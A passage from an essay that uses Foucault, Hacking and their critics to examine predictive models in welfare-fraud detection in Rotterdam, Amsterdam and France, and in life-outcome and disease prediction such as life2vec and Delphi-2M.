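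Converting these notes into inputs for the model removed most of their meaning. The comment field became 1 if the caseworker had written anything and 0 if not, so "shows no desire to achieve results" counted the same as its opposite. The manual for caseworkers did not mention that the model used their notes. Half the people had the code 0 in the variable for a recipient's language, and the city could not say what 0 meant. Koopman's argument that a form determines in advance which facts count applies here, although nobody seems to have decided much in advance in this case.

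The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated before, and the target was whether investigators had found a breach of the rules. The city labelled a breach "fraud" even if it was an honest mistake. Rotterdam said that many breaches arise because recipients must report small changes immediately, through a process that many of them don't understand. The city used the predictions to look for cheats, but a model with this target can at best predict whose file will have something wrong with it, and people who struggle with Dutch forms may well have more wrong with theirs.

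To fit the model, the program built 500 decision trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree sorts people by up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is female, and gives each person a number. These numbers are combined and rescaled to give a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score, treated the top tenth as high risk, and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year from the top of the list. Some people only had to send in documents, while others had a home visit. During one visit, inspectors went through a mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes and asked her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint.

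The reporters tested the model by changing one thing at a time. They began with the profile of a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815 on a list where the high-risk zone begins at about 27,000. Changing the sex to female moved the profile up 4,542 places. Two children added 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying the bills 1,959. The profile was now that of a single mother with money problems, and it ranked 28,717, inside the high-risk zone.

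To compare groups, Lighthouse made two copies of the training data that differed in one respect, such as listing everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Being a woman rather than a man made a person 1.25 times as likely to be placed in the high-risk group, and having poor rather than good Dutch made a person 2.2 times as likely. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be placed there as a single Dutch man. Age affected the scores most, and young people scored highest, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample.

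Lighthouse could not check whether the model was wrong about anyone, because the city withheld the outcomes of its investigations. Parents, for example, may really have had more errors in their files, since they have more changes to report.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found its model 50% better than picking people at random, while Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing". Some arithmetic suggests that both descriptions are fair. Random checks in Rotterdam found a breach in about 21% of cases. If the rate among people the model listed as high-risk was 50% higher, about 32 of every 100 had broken a rule and 68 had not. If the list held a tenth of all recipients, it would include 15% of the rule-breakers and almost 9% of everyone else, compared with 10% of each group if the city chose people at random.

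Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. External auditors had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them, as the Pulitzer Center reports, and that some of its data risked producing biased results. By then the city had changed the selection of variables four times, and it accepted that no version could be completely free of bias.

### How checks create the record

A welfare office uses a model of this kind to choose whom to check next, based on the results of past checks. Suppose that two districts, A and B, each have 1,000 recipients, 200 of whom have an error in their file. The office has time for 300 checks a year. In the first year it happens to check twice as many people in B as in A. In the second year it chooses whom to check using a model that counts anyone without a recorded error as having no error.

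| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an error in their file | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Checks in the first year | 100 | 200 |
| Errors found | 20 | 40 |
| Recorded errors per recipient | 2% | 4% |
| Checks in the second year, highest scores first | 0 | 300 |
| Errors found | 0 | 60 |
| Recorded errors per recipient | 0% | 6% |

After two years, the records make district A look honest and district B look dishonest, even though every entry is true and inspectors treated people in B no more harshly than people in A.

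Dividing the errors by the number of checks instead gives 20% for both districts in the first year, so the apparent difference disappears. Rotterdam did something similar by training its model only on people it had investigated. But this works only if inspectors choose people in the same way everywhere. Suppose that 100 of the checks in B were random and the other 100 followed tips from neighbours, half of which were right. Inspectors would find 20 errors from the random checks and 50 from the tips, so B's rate would be 70 in 200, or 35%, against A's 20%. The next model would then treat living in B as a sign of fraud.

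Rotterdam trained its model on random checks, anonymous tips and themed checks, such as all men in a certain postcode. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random checks, so the selection certainly skewed the data. The city also retrained the model each year. A feedback loop is therefore a plausible explanation of Rotterdam's scores, but no one has been able to measure its effect, because nobody outside the city government knows which groups the skew affected.

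### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Until 2007, Amsterdam visited the home of every welfare applicant, and even in recent years more than half of its investigations of applications found nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that in 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would replace caseworkers in deciding which applications to investigate. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, with better reason, and to save about €2.4 million a year.

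Amsterdam's Smart Check avoided most of what had gone wrong in Rotterdam. It used 15 variables, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of recorded addresses, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. Staff could see how each variable affected a score. But the training data came from 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

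The city then had to decide what "fair" meant, and the figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained for the first version show why this was hard. The model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among applicants with nothing wrong, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. Both comparisons suggest that it treated non-Dutch applicants worse. But 40% of the Dutch applicants it flagged had nothing wrong, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch, so by that measure it treated Dutch applicants worse. If the groups really differ in how often their applications need investigating, no adjustment of an imperfect model can make all three rates equal across the groups.

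Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. When staff ran the model on a year of recent applications, it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. In response, the data scientists gave less weight in training to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had made serious errors, and more weight to those in which such an applicant had made none. They did the opposite for Western applicants, and most of the gap disappeared. The team had also measured caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do, and found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

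In the 2023 pilot the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than officials had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It was also biased again, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse suggests that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not why the bias reversed. Chance may have played some part because there were so few applications.

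Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Staff on the project had wanted another year. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had just measured, and Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, called this "a bit like no decision". The city had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

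The sharpest criticism of Smart Check came from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, and did not depend on any of these results. The council met the designers three times and persuaded them to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The city overruled the council and continued the experiment.

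Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city informally, asked why it did not build a model to find people who were entitled to benefits but had never applied. Such a model would have used much the same records, with a different target, to define a person as someone the city owed money.

### Does a score still concern a person?

Some scholars would deny that either city was examining anyone in Foucault's sense. Several of them draw on an essay about control by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze to argue that profiling breaks the individual up into data. The criminologists Mariana Valverde and Michael Mopas wrote that officials now manage high-risk groups and no longer try to separate the deviant from the normal. Rouvroy holds that algorithmic government ignores people as moral agents and adjusts only their surroundings. One likely source for this view is a 1978 lecture in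 which Foucault described how eighteenth-century officials dealt with smallpox. They calculated death or infection rates for different groups and aimed inoculation at small children, whose rate was far above the average, without needing to judge any particular child.

Paul de Laat (2019), in *The disciplinary power of predictive algorithms*, argues that most predictive models still discipline individuals. A welfare office sets the norm before any statistics are involved, by defining what a bad recipient is. The program then looks for the line that best divides the people who fit that definition from those who don't. De Laat grants that training breaks people up into data, and that the former recipients whose records the program uses never reappear as persons. But the office then applies the finished model to someone new, scores that one person, and decides what to do about her. She attracts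 close attention, which may lead to a sanction. He makes an exception for marketing, where companies want to win customers over and have no rule to enforce.

The Rotterdam case mostly supports De Laat, because the city ranked people individually and inspectors visited them individually. He is less convincing when he says that people cannot get an explanation because the models are black boxes, since Amsterdam chose a model that its staff could interpret.

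The other side has a point about training, however. In Foucault's book, discipline improves people by its own standards. De Laat gives the example of a soldier who misses the target and knows that he must shoot again, but admits that someone with a bad score has no such guidance. He expects people to guess what looks suspicious and avoid it, for instance by not buying a one-way air ticket in cash. It is hard to see what a welfare recipient in Rotterdam could have avoided, when being young and having children raised her score. She learned nothing from the score itself. It determined who would be investigated, and the discipline came from the investigation.

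De Laat also warns against reading Foucault as having foreseen predictive models. Foucault wrote that psychiatrists in the criminal courts showed how an accused man already resembled his crime before he committed it. They knew the crime and assumed that the man was guilty, so they could always find something in his past to explain the crime. A predictive model has to work forwards, starting with a population in which most people have done nothing wrong, and it uses any correlation that helps, whether or not it is causal.

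### A model that barely beat a lottery

The low accuracy of Rotterdam's model also raises a problem for Foucault's claim that power and knowledge depend on each other. The city ran thousands of investigations based on a ranking only slightly better than random selection. A sceptic could say that the city exercised power without knowledge, and that the computer merely made this look respectable. On this view, Rotterdam's problem was incompetence, which can be explained without a theory of knowledge.

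A possible Foucauldian defence makes Foucault's thesis too hard to refute. It holds that savoir means an organised field with its own objects, rather than true belief. Rotterdam had such objects, namely 315 variables and a category of high-risk recipient on which officials acted. But if a nearly random ranking counts as knowledge, it is hard to imagine what could count against the thesis.

A better answer to the sceptic, who is right about the model, is that the welfare office gained knowledge by using its power to investigate. However a household was selected, the inspector learned who lived there and what was in the bank account, and the result could be added to the training data. The office would also have gained knowledge by selecting households at random. It is doubtful that richer data would have made the model's predictions much better, because life outcomes have proved hard to predict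 elsewhere.

Amsterdam learned how its model behaved and stopped using it as a result. This poses a different difficulty for Foucault's 1972 formula, which has no obvious place for knowledge that makes an official give something up.

The critique of capital explains more here than it did with the American databases, mainly because the norm comes from the labour market. Caseworkers estimated how long a recipient would need to find a job, and judged hair and clothes by whether they would suit an application. Nineteenth-century poor-law officials had also wanted to know who could work. The fees Accenture and Deloitte earned are a small part of the explanation, and neither city was selling its records. A Marxist can explain why the office asked how employable recipients were, but explaining how an uncoded language or the mere presence of a comment could make an investigation more likely requires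 an analysis of the records.

### The French score and the law in 2026

Dutch judges ruled on an older system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), before either city gave up its own. SyRI let public agencies flag likely fraud by combining files on subjects such as work, tax, housing and benefits, and they used it in poor neighbourhoods. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government would not disclose the risk model, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked or whether it discriminated, and the law had too few safeguards to make up for this. The judges did accept that a state may use new technology against fraud.

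That reasoning leaves open what should happen when an agency publishes its model, as one in France now has. The national family-benefits agency, Cnaf, pays 13.8 million households and has scored them since 2010. In January 2026 it introduced a new model and published the variables and their weights. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital-rights group that is suing the agency, pointed out in a court filing that Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of its current source code five days after putting the new version on its website.

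Parts of Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) read like a reply to the Rotterdam investigation. The agency trained the model on 12,000 randomly chosen files that it had checked, so tips and hunches could not skew the sample. It will keep the model unchanged for several years, which prevents a feedback loop. The model predicts overpayments of at least €600 that last at least six months, whether or not anyone intended them, and 18% of the files in the random sample had one. Cnaf excluded sex, nationality, address, past checks and how often people contact the office. It considered disability benefits but left them out because they did not improve the predictions enough.

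The remaining variables mostly describe complicated households with low or irregular incomes. In the version for the period before a recent reform, a child over 19 multiplies the odds of a large overpayment by 1.5, and more than €250 a month of in-work benefit multiplies them by 2.7. A household with both has about four times the odds of an otherwise identical household with neither. Cnaf's explanation is that the in-work benefit requires a declaration every three months and that parents may forget to report what a grown-up child earns. It also argues that random checks would fall more heavily than score-based checks on households with no income, which have less to get wrong.

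If Cnaf is right, its ranking directs inspectors towards poor families because it is accurate. In 2024 the previous model prompted 166,000 checks. These were under 1% of the agency's checks, most of which are automatic corrections, but 46% of its in-person visits. Only 7% of the checks prompted by the score ended in a finding of fraud.

The recent reform tries to prevent the errors by pre-filling declarations with data from employers and other agencies. This may help recipients more than any score, although it requires linking more files. Recipients can correct the pre-filled amounts, but doing so may make them look more suspicious. The risk score rises by a factor of 2.9 if someone has lowered the amounts in at least two declarations, by more than €150 a month on average, and the specialist unit has not dealt with the corrections.

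Fifteen organisations filed a lawsuit against the score in October 2024. By January 2026 there were 25, and La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) said that they expected a hearing that spring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They want a ban, and an opinion from the state's human-rights ombudsman supports them. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale would make checks random wherever nothing suggests fraud. The minutes of an ethics committee at Cnaf also record the risk that, if inspectors follow the score in practice, a court may treat it as an automated decision, which European data-protection law restricts, even though a person signs off each check. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of German credit scores in December 2023.

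The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties such as documentation, human oversight and registration for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. As passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 and gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest. It is also unclear whether the Act covers the French score. The model is a logistic regression, the same simple type as in the earlier school example, and Cnaf writes in its note that its rules on algorithms may eventually cover artificial intelligence.

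Inspectors can do much of their work without a model. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) brought another case, against the arrangements under which French police request several thousand benefit checks a year and share their files with inspectors. A former inspector told the group that colleagues note the number plates of cars parked outside a home and ask the police who owns them, usually to find out whether a woman lives alone. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked at the office secretly recorded a male friend's visits. Grumböck took the office to court and won.

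## Predicting illness and death from population records

Health records are a harder case for Foucault than welfare checks, because hardly anyone disputes that they benefit the people in them. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, the doctor John Snow took the addresses of the dead from the state's register of deaths and found out which company had supplied each house with water. In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), he reported 315 deaths for every 10,000 houses whose water came from a foul stretch of the Thames, against 37 for every 10,000 whose supplier had moved its intake upstream. He could make this comparison because Parliament had ordered officials to record every death and its cause. A reader may fairly ask why it matters that state power produced the records, if the finding was true and could save lives.

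### Biopower

In the last part of *The Will to Knowledge*, his 1976 volume on sexuality, Foucault argued that kings had once held power over their subjects' lives chiefly because they could put them to death. From the seventeenth century onwards, European states took on the different task of keeping their people alive, healthy, numerous and fit for work. Foucault called this power over life "biopower".

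One form of biopower trains individual bodies in schools, barracks and workshops, and relies on the examination. The other developed in the eighteenth century and acts on the population. A population has a birth rate, a death rate and a life expectancy, which describe the group rather than any one person. Officials can change these figures without giving orders to individuals, for instance by draining a marsh or laying a sewer. Calculating a death rate, however, requires registering deaths and counting the living. Sex interested Foucault because both forms of power applied to it. A doctor could supervise a child's habits while a ministry tried to raise the birth rate.

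Foucault acknowledged the benefits. He wrote that famine and plague were already receding in Europe before the French Revolution, and that people later turned the state's interest in their lives into demands of their own, such as a right to health. But he warned that a state which justifies itself by protecting a population can also kill on a new scale in that population's name. In the Netherlands, an example he didn't use, municipal registers recorded religion, and after 1940 the German occupiers used them to find Jews. About three quarters of the country's Jews died, a much higher share than in Belgium or France, though historians disagree about how much the registers contributed. In March 1943 a resistance group set fire to the register in Amsterdam.

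Foucault also called biopower indispensable to capitalism, which needed healthy workers in suitable numbers. That explains much of nineteenth-century public health, but it fits Snow's work less well, because he used a state register to produce evidence against a private water company.

### Hacking on counting and classifying

In *Biopower and the Avalanche of Printed Numbers* (1982), the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking described an enormous growth in published statistics between 1820 and 1840, when governments began to print tables of crimes, suicides and diseases. The tables created a demand for categories. Hacking remarked that in most countries it is now illegal to die of anything that is not on the World Health Organization's list of causes. The two models described below take their vocabulary from ICD-10, an edition of that list.

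In *Making Up People* (1986) and later work, Hacking argued that some categories change the people they describe. People learn how experts have classified them and behave differently, or others treat them differently, until the experts have to revise the category. He called this a "looping effect". His best-known example is multiple personality, which doctors rarely diagnosed before the 1970s. Thousands of patients then received the diagnosis, and they reported more and more personalities.

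Looping can occur in medicine, although much of the field seems safe from it because a tumour doesn't react to its code in the register. A person whose doctor tells her that she is at high risk of a tumour may stop smoking, ask for scans or worry for years. If she stops smoking and stays well, hearing the prediction has helped to make it false.

### Danish lives as sequences

Denmark gives every resident a personal number, which its statistical office can use to link a person's wages, jobs, addresses and hospital visits. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used these records to build life2vec. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which relates each item in a sequence to the others. Here, each sequence is made up of the events in one person's life. After filtering, the data covered about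 3.25 million people aged 25 to 65, with events from 2008 to 2015 recorded to the day.

The researchers first turned each record into a short "sentence" in an artificial language. A month's pay might become four symbols, one each for the job, industry, municipality and income, which they divided into 100 levels. Each hospital diagnosis became one of 704 symbols. Every event also included the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008.

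Training had two stages. In the first, the program hid some of the symbols in each person's record and adjusted the model's weights until the model could predict them from the rest. It also trained the model to recognise when events were in the wrong order. The model received the 100 income levels as arbitrary symbols, but by the end of this stage it had arranged them from lowest to highest. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to answer a particular question, such as who would die within four years of 1 January 2016.

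They asked that question about people no older than 55, whose deaths are hard to predict because they are rare. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than older methods. A managerial job or a high income moved the prediction towards survival, while being male, doing skilled manual work or having a psychiatric diagnosis moved it towards death. These associations would surprise few demographers. Savcisens and colleagues also looked at five people who died although the model had rated them likely to survive. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack.

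The model could also predict aspects of personality, which no register had recorded. Almost 10,000 of the people had filled in a personality questionnaire, and life2vec predicted their answers to four items about extraversion better than random guessing did. It also did better than another neural network, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of the items. The wage records that employers submit for tax purposes therefore contain a little information about personality, such as whether someone likes to speak for a group.

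Nobody may use life2vec to make decisions about individuals or to profile them. The data stay inside Statistics Denmark, which removes names and logs all access. Savcisens and colleagues call the model a research prototype, want its fairness audited before any practical use, and warn that its patterns may not hold outside Denmark.

### Forecasting a thousand diseases

Delphi-2M predicts only illness and death, but it covers 1,256 diagnoses at once. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about half a million British volunteers between 2006 and 2010 (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, 2025). Each record lists a person's diagnoses, the age at which each first appeared, and the person's sex, smoking, drinking and body mass index. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet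 proposed this index, the ratio of weight to squared height, in the 1830s, during what Hacking calls the "avalanche of printed numbers".

The researchers adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to handle time. Illnesses, unlike words in a text, come at irregular intervals, so the researchers replaced each word's position with the person's age. They also made the model produce a rate for every diagnosis, which gives both the likely next event and the likely wait before it. A program can simulate the rest of a person's medical history by drawing an event at random from these rates, adding it to the record and repeating.

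Shmatko and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the probability that the model predicted a higher rate of a disease for a person who later developed it than for someone of the same sex and similar age who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Delphi-2M averaged 0.76 across diagnoses, and 0.70 when predicting ten years ahead. It predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the scores doctors already use, but did worse on diabetes than a single blood test. It scored 0.97 for death. Many of those predictions came shortly after a grave diagnosis, and in one case a finding of pancreatic cancer raised the predicted death rate almost ten-thousandfold.

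The model was also well calibrated: its predicted rates of illness matched the observed rates in each five-year age band. A well-calibrated model can still be a poor guide to which individuals will fall ill. Suppose that 10 people in a town of 1,000 will develop a certain cancer, and that a model gives 100 residents a risk of 4% and the other 900 a risk of 0.67%. If four of the 100 and six of the 900 fall ill, the model is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is about 0.65. A health service that offered scans only to the 100 could reach four of the ten cases, but it would miss the six in the low-risk group and offer scans to 96 people who will never get the cancer.

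The simulations also matched the population better than the individual. When the researchers simulated people's lives from age 60, the disease rates at ages 70 to 75 came out close to the real ones. But only 17% of the simulated diagnoses in the first year were correct for the person concerned, and the share was below 14% after 20 years. Predictions from age and sex alone got 12% to 13% right. The model does well at describing a population in Foucault's sense, with its own rates of disease.

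Some of the patterns came from how the records were made. Biobank participants are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population, and all of them had lived long enough to join. Hospital records were also missing for some people. Hospitals diagnose 93% of septicaemia cases, and the model predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people with none. Some of those with records were no doubt sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think that part of the difference reflects whose hospital files the Biobank had obtained. When they ran the unchanged model on 1.93 million Danes, the average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar British test, so most of the patterns seem to be real.

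They suggest using such models to find people who need screening before the usual age, and to help health services, insurers and governments plan. More screening would produce more diagnoses, which could start a feedback loop like the one suspected in Rotterdam.

### How predictable is a life?

Social scientists had reason to doubt that more data would make individual lives predictable. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Researchers had followed children in 4,242 American families from birth to age nine and recorded 12,942 variables about each family. In the challenge, 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job.

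The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that a more sophisticated method would not have helped much.

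Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, concluded in an article from Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. To find out more, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the error of any prediction into two parts:

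E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here X is everything on record about a person, Y is the outcome, and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right measures how much outcomes vary among people with identical records, and no algorithm can reduce it. The second measures how far the prediction is from the average outcome for those people, and better methods or more cases can reduce it.

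The interviews suggested sources of the first kind of error. Charles, a boy who attended school online, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but got 1.75. For that one term he had moved from the dining room, where his parents could see him, to the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother ordered him back upstairs. A girl's father had died after the last round of questions. Another girl, whom an elderly neighbour used to get ready for school, did much better than predicted. The survey could perhaps have asked about neighbours, but answers collected at age nine could not have recorded Charles's move to the basement years later.

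Savcisens and colleagues knew of the challenge and argued that highly detailed registers led to a different conclusion. A Dutch competition has since tested a similar idea on births. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey with 1,382 usable cases, and a smaller group also used registers covering nearly six million people.

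The best model built on the registers found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of those it picked out did have one. A version of life2vec did slightly worse than an ordinary set of decision trees. Extra data hardly helped beyond about 100,000 cases. The state's registers covered six million people, but this did not make up for lacking a question that the survey asked, which was whether people wanted a child. A model that used only the answers to that question beat most of the entries in the survey part of the competition.

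Sivak and colleagues also simulated the biology of conception to estimate the best score any model could reach. Even with perfect knowledge of people's ages, partners and plans, a model would fall short of a perfect score, because the time couples take to conceive varies by chance and some pregnancies fail. The best models still scored well below this limit. But the registers left out medical records, and births depend on people's decisions more than most early deaths do, so this result doesn't refute life2vec's.

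Predictability depends heavily on the outcome being predicted and the records used. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best algorithm explained 1.3% of the variation in age at death from basic social data, and predicted that most people would die between the ages of 76 and 82. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model trained on data from about 65,000 people that beat traditional methods across 18 tasks. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that essays by British people born in 1958 predicted these outcomes about as well as genetic data, or better. Most of this evidence should reassure anyone who fears that the state can predict the future from a register, at least for individual lives.

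### Europe's duty to share

UK Biobank's participants volunteered, but the European Health Data Space will require organisations that hold health data to make them available for "secondary use", meaning purposes other than treating the patient. The European Union created the scheme by a regulation of February 2025. The duty applies from March 2029 and exempts individual researchers and very small firms. It covers 17 categories of data, including medical records, reimbursement claims, disease registries and data from wellness apps. Genetic data, clinical trial data and information about social conditions and behaviour will be covered from March 2031.

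A researcher or company will apply to a national access body for a permit, which can last ten years and be renewed once for up to ten more. The user will work on the data in a secure computing environment and may take out only results that do not identify anyone. Permitted purposes include research, health policy and training algorithms. The regulation forbids using the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, to refuse them insurance or credit, to raise their premiums or to advertise. The access bodies must publish the permits they grant, and users must publish their results.

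People may opt out at any time without giving a reason, and may change their minds. But opting out doesn't affect existing permits, so someone's records could remain in a project for many years. A member state may also pass a law that lets public bodies, or others working for them, use the records of people who have opted out for public health or important research if they cannot get the data another way. In BBMRI-ERIC's *Opt-out from secondary use under the EHDS Regulation* (2025), patient representatives ask countries to apply the right in a harmonised way. TEHDAS2's *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (2026) now gives the access bodies some guidance.

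The exception addresses a real statistical problem. Suppose that 20,000 people in a region of one million have a stigmatised illness, and that 20% of them opt out but only 5% of everyone else does. The rate in the records would be 1.7%, when the true rate is 2%. The region might then plan too few clinics, and the people who opted out would be among those who could not get an appointment.

Opting out also gives a person less control than it seems to. Shmatko and colleagues trained a second Delphi model entirely on simulated patients, and it performed almost as well as the original. Once a model has captured the patterns in a population, those patterns apply to everyone who resembles the people in the data, including those who withheld their records.

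The critique of capital clearly applies here, because firms will be able to develop products from records that public health systems paid to create, for fees tied to the cost of supplying them. Gamez (2023), in *Inhuman Hermeneutics of the Self*, argues that collecting ever more data for profit continues the biopolitics Foucault described. But part of the problem concerns the accumulation of knowledge, whoever owns the companies. A country that had nationalised its drug companies would still want everyone's records, and would still have to decide whether a sick person may refuse.

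### Can Foucault criticise this knowledge?

Three philosophers raised objections to Foucault in the 1980s that health records make more pressing. In *Foucault on Freedom and Truth* (1984), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that the idea of power makes sense only alongside those of freedom and truth. On his view, power must stop people from doing or seeing something, and a critic who exposes it must claim to show how things really are. If every regime has its own truth, as Foucault sometimes suggested, there is no underlying truth for the critic to reveal. Taylor also criticized Foucault for refusing to count the modern concern with relieving suffering as a gain.

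The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas applied the argument to Foucault's own books. If claims to truth are only effects of power, he wrote in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), then so are Foucault's histories, and readers have no reason to prefer them to the histories they replace.

Foucault's lectures on Nietzsche are open to this charge, but his thesis of power-knowledge, which concerns how fields of knowledge form, is much less so. He later said that he laughed when people credited him with the view that knowledge is power, since he would hardly have needed to study how the two were related if they were identical. He can accept that Snow was right about the water and also claim that his own account of the registers is right, which historians can check in the archives.

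The American philosopher Nancy Fraser raised an objection that is harder to answer. She accepted much of Foucault's description of modern power, but in *Foucault on Modern Power* (1981) she asked why, on his account, anyone should resist domination rather than submit to it. He used the word "power" for many different things and gave no standard for telling the acceptable ones from the rest. Biopower covers both the register Snow used against cholera and the registers the occupiers used in Amsterdam. Everybody can tell these apart, but the concept doesn't explain how. The European regulation does at least offer a standard, by forbidding decisions that harm the people in the data.

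Gamez finds a possible reply in Foucault's late essays on the Enlightenment, where critique begins with a refusal to be governed in the way one has been. Foucault also said in a 1983 interview that his point was "not that everything is bad, but that everything is dangerous". He preferred to leave the verdict to the people affected, who in Amsterdam's case would include the benefit recipients who told the city to stop its experiment. This is defensible, but it passes Fraser's question to those people without answering it, because they need reasons too, and some dangers are much worse than others.

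### When the origin of a finding matters

Knowledge with a coercive origin is not necessarily suspect. Parliament's power over registrars, for example, has no bearing on whether dirty water spreads cholera. To conclude from Foucault's histories that such knowledge must be suspect would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true only by its origin.

How people made the records matters when their methods would have produced the same result whether or not it was true. Delphi-2M's inflated rates of septicaemia are an example. Testing the model on other Biobank participants could not reveal the problem, because their records had the same gaps. The researchers found it by asking which office had supplied each diagnosis, a question Foucault would have recognised. The answer discredited only some of the associations. His kind of history can therefore help check data, though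 a statistician can do this without having read him.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams showed that a genealogy can even strengthen a belief. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he imagined a small group who need to pool what they know, since a person in one place can see a danger that others cannot. Its members must form beliefs carefully (Williams called this Accuracy) and say what they believe (Sincerity). Each member may sometimes gain by deceiving the others, so the pooling of knowledge survives only if people value truthfulness for its own sake. Someone who learns that truthfulness arose from the need to share knowledge has no reason to give it up, and may value it more.

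A disease register also pools what people in different places have seen, so Williams's story supports it to some extent. But his imaginary people tell one another things, whereas patients in a register seldom decide what it records and may never hear what researchers found. Williams's test for less equal arrangements was whether people would still accept them if they understood how they had come to accept them. Publishing permits and results makes it easier for Europeans to apply that test to their own records.

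Koopman, whose work on data formats applied to the American databases, uses Williams to explain what sets Foucault apart. *Genealogy as Critique* (2013) distinguishes genealogies meant to undermine a practice, like Nietzsche's, from those meant to defend one, like Williams's. In Koopman's view, Foucault did neither. He showed how a practice developed in response to certain problems and what new problems it created, and left people to work out a response. On this reading, Foucault doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because he isn't trying to refute anything.

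Koopman's reading makes Foucault easier to defend, though it may also make him milder than he was. Few readers finish *Discipline and Punish* thinking he was neutral about prisons. But the reading suits health records, where the findings are often true and useful and the disputes are about the terms on which people supply their data. A genealogist can show a European legislature that registers built to protect people's health have served other purposes before. The legislature will need other arguments, including Fraser's, to settle whether the state may use the records of someone who has opted out.

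## Ranking a social media feed

A health register holds events that a doctor or clerk thought worth recording. Social media companies record much smaller things, such as how long someone looked at a photograph, and use them to decide what to show that person next. They don't order anyone to read or share a post. Foucault described a kind of power that works largely without orders. *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2013) extended his theory to automated systems and made the bolder claim that these systems bypass people's capacity to reflect. Two recent experiments on Twitter, now called X, help to test that claim.

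### Steering conduct

In his 1978 lectures, Foucault introduced the word "governmentality" for ways of governing that steer what people do. One of his examples was the grain trade in eighteenth-century France. To prevent famine, officials had long capped the price of grain and punished hoarders. Reformers objected that low prices discouraged farmers from sowing and merchants from delivering. They wanted officials to let the price rise in a hungry town, because merchants would then bring grain there to make money. Foucault noticed that some people might starve under this policy before enough grain arrived.

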